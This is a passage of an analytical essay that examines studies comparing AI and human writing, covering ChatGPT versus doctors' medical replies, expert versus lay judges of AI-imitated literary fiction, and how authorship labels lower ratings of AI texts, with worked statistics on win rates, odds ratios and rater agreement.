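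Critics had three main objections. First, ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, averaging 211 words compared with the doctors' 52. Second, the doctors were writing unpaid, for strangers, and had little reason to spend long on a reply. Third, no one in the study was treating a patient. The doctors had no medical records, couldn't examine anyone, and mostly replied once, whereas in a consultation a doctor can ask questions before giving advice. ChatGPT had no records either, so both sides had the same information, but much less than a doctor normally has.

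Later work on forum replies has confirmed the result without resolving these objections. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot higher for quality and empathy. The researchers then coded the answers and found that the chatbot's contained more reassurance, more medical information and more encouragement to follow up, and seemed less hurried. One would expect volunteers to hurry, and the study can't show whether the same doctors would sound hurried with their own patients.

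*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) used models several generations newer than those of 2023, but again took its human answers from Reddit users whose accounts had a physician tag. The human comparison group therefore had the same weakness as before. Assessors gave Gemini 2.5 Pro over 90% favourable ratings in nine of ten areas. They gave the Reddit replies at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine of the ten.

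Studies with other kinds of human answers have had mixed results. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians in real-world counselling on drug treatment. The physicians did better even though their answers were shorter (a median of 77 words against the chatbot's 186), so length alone doesn't decide such comparisons. However, the three evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time, which could have influenced their ratings.

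*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) compared chatbots with experts and reached the opposite result. The chatbots' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery were more accurate and complete than the experts', and less often misleading or potentially harmful. But the researchers deliberately chose general questions they expected chatbots to answer correctly. The two studies can both be right if chatbots are better at explaining common knowledge to patients and physicians are better at answering difficult drug questions.

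In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten exchanges between patients and their healthcare providers from medical records, and asked ChatGPT to write about as many words as the provider had. The human answers therefore came from ordinary paid work and were similar in length to ChatGPT's, which avoids two of the problems with the Reddit study. Nov and colleagues tested whether people could tell the two apart and how far they trusted chatbots, so their study doesn't show which answers were better.

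### Testing the human side of a claim

A comparison doesn't establish a claim if the human work would have been better with the time, pay, context and length that the claim implies. "ChatGPT writes better answers than doctors" implies doctors who are doing their job. The 79% figure doesn't establish that claim, because the Reddit volunteers would probably have written better answers with ten paid minutes and the patient's history. The figure does support the narrower claim that "ChatGPT writes better answers than people get on r/AskDocs" well, because that claim implies only the conditions the doctors actually had.

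It is also possible to estimate how large an improvement would change the result. Suppose the quality of AI answers and human answers follows two bell curves with the same spread. If the AI's average is d standard deviations above the human average, its win rate is

win rate = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A win rate of 79% corresponds to d = 1.14. Better conditions for the humans would raise their average and reduce d.

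| Improvement in the human answers (standard deviations) | AI's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 40% |

Under these assumptions, the doctors' replies would have to improve by a little over one standard deviation to match the AI's, which would make an average reply better than about 87% of the original ones. More time and pay might achieve this, but nobody has measured it for the Reddit doctors. A large AI lead disappeared completely when commissioned summaries replaced bullet points, but the 2025 translation results show that better test conditions don't always eliminate the AI's lead.

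Better conditions can help the AI too. In 2018, Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so only the human could use the rest of the article. Current models can read the whole document. A chatbot with access to a patient's records might give better advice than one that sees a single forum post. Giving extra context only to the humans tests a different claim from giving it to both the humans and the AI.

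Defenders of the original comparisons can reply that people often work under such limits in practice. Doctors answer messages between appointments, and translation agencies work to deadlines and budgets. An AI that improves on the answer a busy doctor has time to write is useful even if the doctor could do better with an hour to spare. Some patients get no answer at all. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, which compared ChatGPT with specialists on a German advice website, excluded questions that no specialist had answered. That exclusion is reasonable in a comparison of answers, but it leaves out the people a chatbot might help most.

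This is a good argument when the limits in the study match those of the job. WMT's agency translations come fairly close to this, because many customers buy much the same service. The benchmark workers on $3.60 an hour and the Reddit volunteers didn't work under any profession's normal conditions. The argument also concerns usefulness rather than ability. If a clinic's doctors write worse messages than a chatbot because they have two minutes for each, the clinic has good reason to consider the chatbot, but it could also give the doctors more time or let them edit the chatbot's drafts. To choose, it would need to compare the cost and quality of all three options.

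## Expert and lay raters

Expert raters often reject AI writing that lay raters like. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares six studies with conflicting results about AI and human writing, and lists who wrote the human texts and who judged them.

| AI writer | Human writers | Judges | Did the AI do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Average writers | Average readers | Yes |
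| Large language model | Top writers | Average readers | Yes |
| Large language model | Writing students | Writing students | About equal |
| Large language model | Average writers | A large language model | About equal |
| Large language model | Professional writers | Literary experts | No |
| Large language model | Professional writers | Literary experts | No |

The AI did better with average readers and worse with literary experts. But in both studies the AI lost, the human writers were professionals, so stronger competition could explain the losses just as well as stricter judges. Porter and Machery's is the only study in the table that pairs top writers with average readers, and its readers preferred AI poems to those of poets such as Shakespeare. This suggests that the judges matter more, but it is only one study, and it covers only poetry. To separate the two explanations, researchers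 have to show the same texts to both kinds of judge.

### One set of texts, two panels

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. For each of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, three of these writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, whose content they had to cover. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

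GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and raters compared each model's excerpts with 50 of the 150 human ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that the writers had to recreate. Each of the 30 resulting models wrote one excerpt, which raters compared with all three human versions.

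Three of the 28 experts judged each pair, though never their own work. Nineteen lay readers also judged each pair when the AI had worked from a prompt, and 21 did when it was fine-tuned. The 516 lay readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through the research site Prolific. Nobody saw a source label. One task asked which excerpt was better written, and another asked which was closer in style to the author's original passage, which was also shown. Readers had to choose one excerpt each time and made 10,920 choices in all.

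| Question and type of AI | Experts choosing the AI | Lay readers choosing the AI | Expert agreement (κ) | Lay agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. A κ of 0.41 on the quality of prompted AI means two experts judging the same pair chose the same excerpt about 77% of the time. Two lay readers did so about 55% of the time, hardly more than the 51% expected by chance.

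When the AI was only prompted, experts rated the human writing higher on quality and lay readers rated the AI's higher. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, and the gap between them on quality shrank from 30 percentage points to 12. But the prompted results cover three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. For GPT-4o alone, the share of experts choosing the AI on quality rose from 19% to 58%, while the share of lay readers rose from 62% to 70%.

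The researchers generated a new excerpt when one from the fine-tuned models left out required content or copied the author's text, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward passages. They describe no such editing of the human excerpts. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so the results don't show how experts would compare an AI's story with one that an MFA writer had written in their own voice.

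The experts' 58% preference for fine-tuned output on quality is the least certain of the four expert results. Chakrabarty and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%, which accounts for differences between readers but not for which excerpts they happened to read. Experts who judged the same pair mostly agreed, so their 270 choices contain less information than 270 independent opinions would. Roughly adjusting for this widens the interval to about 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. The 74% for style stays well above half after the same adjustment.

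*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, counts the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual choices. By that count, experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of prompted pairs. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between experts and lay readers from 38.7 points to 6.7 on quality and eliminated it on style.

An early version of the experiment had 131 lay readers, according to The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books*, and the gap that remained after fine-tuning was not statistically significant. It became significant when the panel grew to 516. Adding participants after a first analysis raises the risk of a false positive, which casts some doubt on the style gap (p = 0.021) but matters little for the much clearer quality gap (p < 0.0001).

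### Converting the odds ratios

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human are (1 − p) / p. The published figure divides one by the other:

odds ratio (OR) = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The win rate is therefore

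p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

The odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing one excerpt over the other, because the analysis counts each choice twice, as a win for one excerpt and a loss for the other. For fine-tuned style, the experts' odds ratio was 8.16. Its square root is 2.86, which gives a preference rate of 2.86 / 3.86, or 74%. Treating 8.16 as ordinary odds would incorrectly give 89%.

The formula matches the probabilities in the paper's supplement. The experts' odds ratio of 1.87 for the quality of fine-tuned AI output converts to 57.8%, the same as in the supplement. The match is slightly looser for prompted AI because the odds ratio combines three models. The experts' 0.13 on quality converts to about 27%, and the supplement's figures for the three models average 27.3%.

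The paper describes the experts as having "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human excerpts over prompted AI. Those figures are odds ratios, and the experts chose the human excerpt only about two and a half times as often as the AI excerpt.

### How the mix of raters changes the verdict

When a panel contains both experts and lay readers, its overall verdict depends on how many there are of each. If s is the share of experts, the AI's win rate for prompted quality is

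pooled win rate = s × 27.3% + (1 − s) × 57.4%

This equals 50% when s is (57.4 − 50) / (57.4 − 27.3), or just under 25%.

| Experts on the panel | AI's pooled win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 42% |
| All | 27% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues had three experts and 19 lay readers judge each pair, so experts made up 14% of the panel. If they had pooled all the choices, prompted AI would have won with 53% of them. With six experts and 16 lay readers per pair, the same AI excerpts would have received 49%.

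The mix can also change which AI model comes first.

| Prompted model | Experts choosing it on quality | Lay readers choosing it on quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% |

GPT-4o ranks first with a panel of only lay readers, but Claude overtakes it once experts make up about 9% of the panel. The lay readers' slight preference for GPT-4o is within the margin of error, and each model was compared with different human excerpts. Still, the experts' preference for Claude is so strong that even a small share of experts would probably determine which model ranks first.

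Chakrabarty and colleagues separated expert and lay raters in their main analysis but pooled them in the author-by-author results. They report that readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. Each author's figure combines nine expert choices with 63 lay ones, so these results mostly reflect lay preferences.

The revised paper also cites the New York Times quiz as independent support. The quiz's 54% is close to the lay readers' 57%, but the quiz had no expert panel and no fine-tuned model, so it can't confirm the experts' verdict or the effect of fine-tuning.

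### Clichés and AI detectors

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that experts switched to preferring AI writing because fine-tuning removed clichés and other features that mark AI prose. To test this, they ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, one of the 30 fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

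In comparisons involving prompted AI, experts tended to avoid excerpts that the AI detector Pangram scored as likely machine-written. The researchers' statistical model estimated that, when judging quality, experts chose an excerpt with a detection score of 0.1 69% of the time and one with a score of 0.9 31% of the time. Lay readers leaned the other way, at 44% and 56%.

This is weaker evidence about the experts' reasons than it may seem. Pangram scored most human excerpts near 0 and most prompted AI excerpts near 1, so preferring low scores was almost the same as preferring human text to prompted AI text. The experts' dislike of high scores is therefore largely the same finding as their dislike of prompted AI. Pangram flagged only one fine-tuned excerpt, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether experts would still reject fine-tuned text that looked machine-made. The estimated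 chance that they would choose such an excerpt is 68%, but the confidence interval runs from 37% to 89%.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible clichés in each excerpt and kept only those that two team members both accepted. They then calculated the percentage of each excerpt's words that belonged to a cliché. This measure accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices when the AI worked from a prompt, and for about 1% after fine-tuning. Adding two other stylistic features raised the 16% to 25%, which leaves three quarters of the link unexplained. Clichés therefore seem to be a small part of what experts disliked.

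The experts gave written reasons for their preferences. In one pair, both excerpts imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte and described a man who comes out as gay by email. The version by prompted GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version, and complained that the AI version had overwrought imagery and an ending that explained what the reader had just seen. When the same human excerpt was paired with one from the fine-tuned model, all three experts preferred the AI version, mainly for its stronger narrative voice.

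Dhillon similarly says in *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026) that experts penalised stock metaphors, over-explained emotions and smoothness that felt unearned, while lay readers gave more weight to clarity and flow.

Tulathimutte was also the hardest author to imitate. Only 18% of all readers chose the fine-tuned AI as closer to his style, although 56% thought its excerpt was better written. Dhillon suggests this is partly because Tulathimutte has published few books for a model to learn from. But across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had no detectable relationship with the AI's success, so his unusual voice is the more likely reason.

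### Experts who were also competitors

The 28 experts judged a contest they had also competed in. They never rated their own excerpts, but they had the same training as the other human writers and an interest in seeing the humans win. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend this by saying that good writers are likely to be good readers, which doesn't address the possible bias.

A stronger defence is that the same experts preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts. If they had been favouring their colleagues, they should have preferred the human excerpts there too. However, they could favour colleagues only when they could tell which excerpt was human, and fine-tuning may have removed the clues that identified the AI's writing along with its flaws. In follow-up interviews, several writers said they were no longer sure they could recognise AI writing.

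The results for Claude make it less likely that experts rejected everything that looked like AI. Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted excerpts, so Claude's were probably about as recognisable as the others. If experts had rejected anything recognisable, they would have treated the three models much the same, but they chose Claude's excerpts more than twice as often as GPT-4o's or Gemini's. Software detection is only a rough guide to what people notice, however, and the experts may still have had a smaller bias against AI.

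Experts have also strongly preferred human writing when none of their own work was in the contest and they had no stake in the result. In the data that Marco and colleagues re-analysed, six editors, scholars and writing instructors compared film synopses by GPT-4 with those of the Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron, and favoured the AI's in 13% of comparisons. A panel of writers, literary agents and creative writing professors favoured AI stories over stories from The New Yorker in 2% of comparisons. These results don't measure the size of the experts' bias in the MFA experiment, because the human authors were more accomplished and most of the AI models were older than those in that experiment.

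### Low agreement among lay readers

Agreement among the lay readers was low, with κ values as low as 0.08, but random choices can't explain a win rate of 57% or 70% for the AI, because they pull the result towards 50%. If half the lay readers had chosen at random on prompted quality, the other half must have chosen the AI about 65% of the time. The researchers also tried to remove careless participants, including anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the required explanation.

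The size of the lay panel makes up for much of the disagreement. A standard formula estimates how reliable the combined verdict of k raters is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = k × κ / [1 + (k − 1) × κ]

For prompted quality, a panel of 19 lay readers with a κ of 0.08 has a reliability of 0.62, and a panel of three experts with a κ of 0.41 has a reliability of 0.68. The lay panel's verdict on a pair therefore predicts another lay panel's verdict about as well as the expert panel's verdict predicts another expert panel's.

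Lay readers preferred the AI's writing on average, but one reader's choice was almost useless for predicting another's, so the average does not show a shared preference. Lay readers may have firm tastes that differ from person to person, or they may have had no strong preference between two competent excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the first explanation. Testing it would require showing people the same pair again some weeks later, because readers with firm tastes would mostly repeat their choices.

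### A model of readers' tastes

Marco and colleagues also explain the conflict between experts and lay readers by taste. They start from the idea that a reader adds up a story's features, each multiplied by how much that reader cares about it:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

U is the reader's overall opinion of the story. Each x is a measured feature, such as sentence length or range of themes, and each w is the weight the reader gives it. An invented example with two features shows how two people can read the same stories with equal care and still disagree.

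| Story | Readability | Range of themes | Score from reader A (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Score from reader B (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI story | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Human story | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Reader A prefers the AI's story and reader B the human's. If "quality" means U, neither is wrong.

To estimate real readers' weights, Marco and colleagues used five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators. For each annotator, they trained a statistical model to use the differences between two stories' features to predict which story the person had rated higher. The model, a random forest, can pick up combinations of features. It predicted better than a simpler method based on weighted sums, so readers' tastes are probably not purely additive.

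Software then sorted the annotators into two groups by the features that mattered most in the predictions, without information about who was an expert. One group was mainly lay readers. Vocabulary, sentence structure and readability mattered most for them, and they tended to like elaborate sentences that were still easy to read. Most of the experts were in the other group, for which the range of themes, sentence rhythm, the variety of rhetorical devices and the emotional course of the story mattered more. The creative writing students were split between the two groups.

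The experts generally preferred stories that were less cheerful and varied more in mood. On the researchers' measure of emotional tone, where higher means more positive, GPT-4's film synopses averaged 0.78 and Pron's 0.05.

The two groups may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the readers. Each dataset had its own annotators, stories and rating questions. Most of the lay readers were business students who rated film synopses of about 80 words, while the experts read much longer work by accomplished authors. If the critics preferred Pron because his plots were more original, emotional tone would still predict their choices, because it happens to distinguish Pron's texts from GPT-4's. The analysis would then make the critics appear to care about tone. The two expert datasets also had only 13 readers between them.

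Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, and that doing so would take an experiment that changes one feature of a story and keeps the others the same. Their results fit the idea that experts and lay readers have different tastes, but don't prove it.

### Missed quality or different taste

Experts and lay readers could disagree because their tastes differ or because experts notice things that lay readers miss. The two questions in the MFA experiment help to distinguish these explanations.

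The style question nearly had a right answer, because readers could compare both excerpts with the original. With prompted AI, lay readers split about evenly, at 51%, as they would if they couldn't see which imitation was closer. The experts mostly agreed that the human imitations were closer. Lay readers could recognise a good imitation when the difference was larger, since 80% chose the fine-tuned AI's. The experts therefore probably noticed smaller differences in style than lay readers did.

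Lay readers chose prompted AI on quality 57% of the time, significantly more than half. Failing to notice clichés would leave a reader indifferent to them, but it wouldn't make the text more attractive. These readers must have liked something about the AI's excerpts, plausibly the clarity and flow that Dhillon mentions. This points to a difference in taste, although a reader could both enjoy the clarity and miss the clichés.

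Lay readers' preference for AI writing depends partly on its quality. In one of the datasets Marco and colleagues used, online workers rated human stories higher than stories from ten older generators on every criterion. The best of those generators was a version of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4.

Farrell's test of Italian short stories is harder to interpret. Professional translators and translation students had earlier read the same two ChatGPT stories and found grammatical errors and phrasing influenced by English. None of the library readers mentioned either. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not cared. The tasks also differed, since Farrell asked the earlier groups to identify the AI texts and asked the library readers only how much they enjoyed each story.

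The experts' higher agreement could mean that they see the same real qualities, or that they learned the same preferences in similar writing workshops. A more direct test would point out the clichés and over-explained endings to lay readers and have them choose again. Those who switched to the human excerpt would probably have missed these problems at first, while those who still preferred the AI's would have a different taste. Neither Chakrabarty and colleagues nor Marco and colleagues ran such a test.

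If the two groups differ mainly in taste, experts can't overrule lay readers about what people enjoy. A publisher of popular fiction would learn more from the 516 lay readers, while a literary magazine would learn more from the 28 experts if its editors and subscribers resemble the MFA writers.

### Results for newer models

The three models in the MFA experiment date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. No published study seems to have had trained writers judge 2026 models in a similar way. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how experts would rate a current model working from a prompt.

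There are reasons to expect a higher figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already reached 43% with experts on quality, and its confidence interval of 33% to 54% includes an even split. Experts also liked short passages written by fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the low scores for prompting came partly from how models wrote by default. Developers may have improved those defaults since then. But if they did so by training on ordinary users' choices, the writing may have become more appealing to lay readers but not to experts.

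## What happens to ratings when the source is stated

Readers in the MFA experiment judged excerpts without knowing where they came from, but readers of books and magazines usually know, or think they know, who wrote the text. In most experiments, people rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. The drop is usually small, but many of the AI's leads over human writers are small too, so a label can change which side wins.

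### Separating the work from its label

Suppose a magazine prints an AI's story and a person's story with true bylines, and readers prefer the person's. They may have liked the story itself more, or just the byline. A crossed design, the arrangement of two sources and two labels described earlier, can separate these explanations. Each letter stands for the average rating from one randomly chosen group of readers.

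| | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI story | a | b |
| Human story | c | d |

The effect of the text (T) is the difference between the rows, and the label effect (L) is the difference between the columns:

T = (a + b) / 2 − (c + d) / 2

L = (b + d) / 2 − (a + c) / 2

The AI's lead is a − d = T − L with true labels and b − c = T + L with reversed labels. A study that uses only true labels measures T − L and can't determine T or L separately. In such a study, a slightly better AI story that is marked down for its label can get the same result as a slightly worse one that isn't.

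Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not*, the Villanova University study of short stories, has this design. Il Foglio reports that participants read six stories each, but according to the preprint's abstract, each person in the main experiment read only one. A news report quoted in the forum post *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones* explains the confusion: the study used six stories in total, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The preprint reports 1,498 participants in this experiment, somewhat fewer than the published version.

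In addition to the AI stories' 6% lead on quality, readers gave ratings about 3% higher under a human label, according to Il Foglio. If the label had the same effect on both kinds of story, and a human story labelled as AI scores 100, the four groups look like this:

| | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI story | 106 | 109 |
| Human story | 100 | 103 |

With true labels, the AI's lead falls from six points to three. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) emphasises the group with the highest ratings, people who read an AI story under a human label. That group would come first whenever AI stories and human labels each raise ratings separately, so its ranking doesn't show that readers were especially drawn to disguised AI writing.

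The 3% difference is better supported than the 6% difference, because all six stories appeared under both labels, while the 6% depends on how good the three human stories were. Three stronger human stories might have reversed it. The main experiment also had no group of readers who weren't told the source, so we can't tell whether the AI label lowered ratings, the human label raised them, or both.

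An AI label can also lower the ratings of human work. In an earlier experiment with swapped labels, people rated stories lower when told that an AI had written them, even if a person had, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Readers would presumably also rate a writer's work lower if they wrongly suspected the writer of using ChatGPT.

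### Three results from the same passages

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, added a blind group. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and one told as a dream. GPT-4 then rewrote the book's plain opening version in each of the 30 styles. It got only a short instruction for each style, and the researchers used its first attempt.

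The 556 participants each saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no source labels. Another saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The third group saw the same labels swapped.

| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's passage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
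| No source | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

A journalist could write three different headlines from this table, all about the same 60 passages. The blind result supports "Readers choose AI over a French classic". The result with true labels supports "AI fails to beat a French classic", since 47.8% is not significantly different from an even split. With reversed labels, the headline could be "Six in ten readers choose AI over Queneau". All three would be imprecise, because readers judged how well a passage fitted a style and did not say which they preferred.

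The AI's result was 61.5% with reversed labels and 47.8% with true labels, a total label effect of 13.7 percentage points. Compared with the blind result, true labels lowered the AI's result by 7.5 points and reversed labels raised it by 6.2. The 1.3-point difference between these effects is far too small to be meaningful given a margin of error of about eight points, so the experiment provides no evidence that true labels hurt the AI more than reversed labels help it. Each pair also carried both labels, so the 7.5-point drop combines any harm from GPT-4's name with any benefit from Queneau's.

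The formulas for the crossed design apply here too, with the AI's lead measured from an even split. The lead was −2.2 points with true labels and +11.5 with reversed ones, which gives T = 4.7 and L = 6.9. The label affected readers' choices somewhat more than whether GPT-4 or Queneau wrote the text. Averaged over the two labelings, readers chose the AI 54.7% of the time, almost exactly the blind figure, as expected if the labels simply pushed people's existing judgments one way or the other.

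Most choices may not have depended on the labels. A net change of 13.7 points means that at least 13.7% of choices, about one in seven, would have gone the other way under the opposite labels. The share is higher if the labels pushed some readers towards the AI and others away from it.

The published intervals treat the roughly 930 choices in each group as independent, although they came from about 185 people and the same 30 pairs of passages. This matters most for the AI's lead in the blind comparison, which could shrink or grow with a different set of 30 styles. The estimated effect of the labels is more reliable because every pair appeared in all three conditions.

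Readers without labels took longer to choose, about 116 seconds compared with roughly 90 for those with labels. This fits the idea that people use the label as a shortcut when a judgment is hard. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to AI models, and the labels affected the models even more strongly than they affected people.

### The average penalty

The largest set of experiments on labels is in Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. They ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. ChatGPT wrote the texts, and the researchers varied what they told people about the author. The experiments therefore measure how a label affects ratings of AI writing and can't show whether people prefer AI writing to human writing.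 On average, readers rated the texts about 6.2% lower when they thought an AI was involved.

In one of the experiments, 2,753 people each read a short piece of fiction by GPT-4. The researchers told some of them that ChatGPT had written it and others that it was by "a participant in a prior study". Readers rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment from 1 to 7, and all three ratings were lower among those told that ChatGPT had written it.

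A 6.2% drop in ratings and a 13.7-point change in choices may come from label effects of about the same size. In the bell-curve model applied earlier to medical answers, a win rate of 47.8% puts GPT-4's passages 0.08 standard deviations below Queneau's, and 61.5% puts them 0.41 above. The change of 0.49 includes two switches of label, because GPT-4's passage gains the human label as Queneau's loses it, so each switch accounts for about 0.25 standard deviations. If we assume that ratings in Raj and colleagues' experiments averaged 5 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.3, a 6.2% drop would be 0.31 points, or 0.24 standard deviations.

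An effect of 0.25 standard deviations would reverse a narrow AI win but not a clear one. The table applies this effect to three blind results from earlier sections.

| Blind comparison | AI's win rate | Estimate with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times quiz | 54% | 47% |
| MFA experiment, lay readers on quality, prompted AI | 57% | 50% |
| MFA experiment, lay readers on quality, fine-tuned AI | 70% | 64% |

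These estimates assume that the label effect carries over from one set of texts to another. The effect could well be larger for the Times quiz, where a label would have named Hilary Mantel or Cormac McCarthy.

A study of personal stories shows both possible outcomes. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* measured how much empathy people felt for stories by humans and by ChatGPT, when they were told who wrote each story and when they were not.

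| ChatGPT's stories | Source shown | Empathy for AI story | Empathy for human story | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from an existing collection | No | 3.83 | 4.01 | −0.18 |
| Taken from an existing collection | Yes | 3.61 | 4.10 | −0.49 |
| Written in response to the participant's own story | No | 4.30 | 3.96 | +0.34 |
| Written in response to the participant's own story | Yes | 4.02 | 3.93 | +0.09 |

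Showing the source lowered the AI stories' scores relative to the human stories' by 0.31 points in one comparison and 0.25 in the other. In the first, the AI stories already trailed and fell further behind. In the second, they went from a clear lead to a difference that was no longer statistically significant. In this study, the label seems to have worked mainly by lowering the AI stories' scores, which fell by 0.22 and 0.28, while the human stories' scores changed by less than 0.1 either way.

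### Attempts to reduce the penalty

Raj and colleagues looked for conditions under which readers wouldn't mind the AI label. They compared poetry with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and cheerful texts with sad ones. They also told readers what the AI could do, described it in more human terms, and presented the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI. None of this reliably reduced the penalty for the label, which Berg calls "sticky" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Even the supposed collaborations got lower ratings than texts by a person alone.

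The researchers conclude that perceived authenticity mediates the penalty, meaning that the AI label lowers readers' ratings of how authentic a text is, and that its effect on the other ratings mostly disappears when a statistical model holds authenticity constant. But in the experiment with 2,753 people, several other measures passed the same test: how human the text seemed, how meaningful it was, how strongly readers responded emotionally, and how much effort they thought had gone into it. The label lowered every measure of this kind that the researchers collected.

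A reader who dislikes the label may rate the text lower on everything, including authenticity. Authenticity would then appear to explain the lower quality rating, when dislike of the label had lowered both ratings. An experiment could test this by directly changing what readers believe about one of the causes, for example by telling some readers that a person had spent a month revising the AI's drafts and others that the person had spent ten minutes.

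When the statistical model held perceived effort constant, the effect of the AI label became positive. Among readers who thought the same effort had gone into the text, those who believed ChatGPT wrote it rated it slightly higher. This suggests that much of the penalty comes from a belief that AI writing is effortless, although this finding has the same weakness as the authenticity result.

The label can also change how people experience a work before they rate it. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, found that people can be less likely to imagine a story while listening to music if they think an AI composed it. A listener who imagines no story and gives the piece a low score may be accurately reporting a duller experience.

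### Why some studies find little or no effect

Some experiments have found no penalty, including early ones by the same team. In 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported a penalty for emotional first-person poems but none for short stories. In one of the 16 later experiments, with 2,755 people, the main analysis found that the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity. That analysis tested the label on one type of text instead of averaging over all of them, so it doesn't establish that the label had no effect on those ratings overall.

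Many studies are too small to detect an effect of this size. With the same assumed figures as before, a researcher would need about 275 readers per label for an 80% chance of detecting a 6.2% penalty. A study with 100 per label would miss it about 60% of the time. Detecting a 3% effect, like the one in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, would take nearly 1,200 per label. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore compatible with the average penalty in the large ones.

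Sample size can't explain every null result. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. Participants were also bad at remembering where the picture had come from, so many may not have noticed the label. If a label lowers ratings by 6.2% among readers who notice it, and only 30% do, the average drop is under 2%. The study also measured newsletter demand, which depends on many things besides the source of one image, while a reader rating a poem right after learning who wrote it has little else to consider besides the poem.

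Genre may explain some of the variation. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that 325 people were less absorbed in a contemporary short story when they thought an AI had written it. Raj and colleagues expected the penalty for an AI label to be larger for stories about people than for stories about other beings. In one experiment, the penalty for creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens, but not when they were animals. The aliens made no significant difference to quality ratings.

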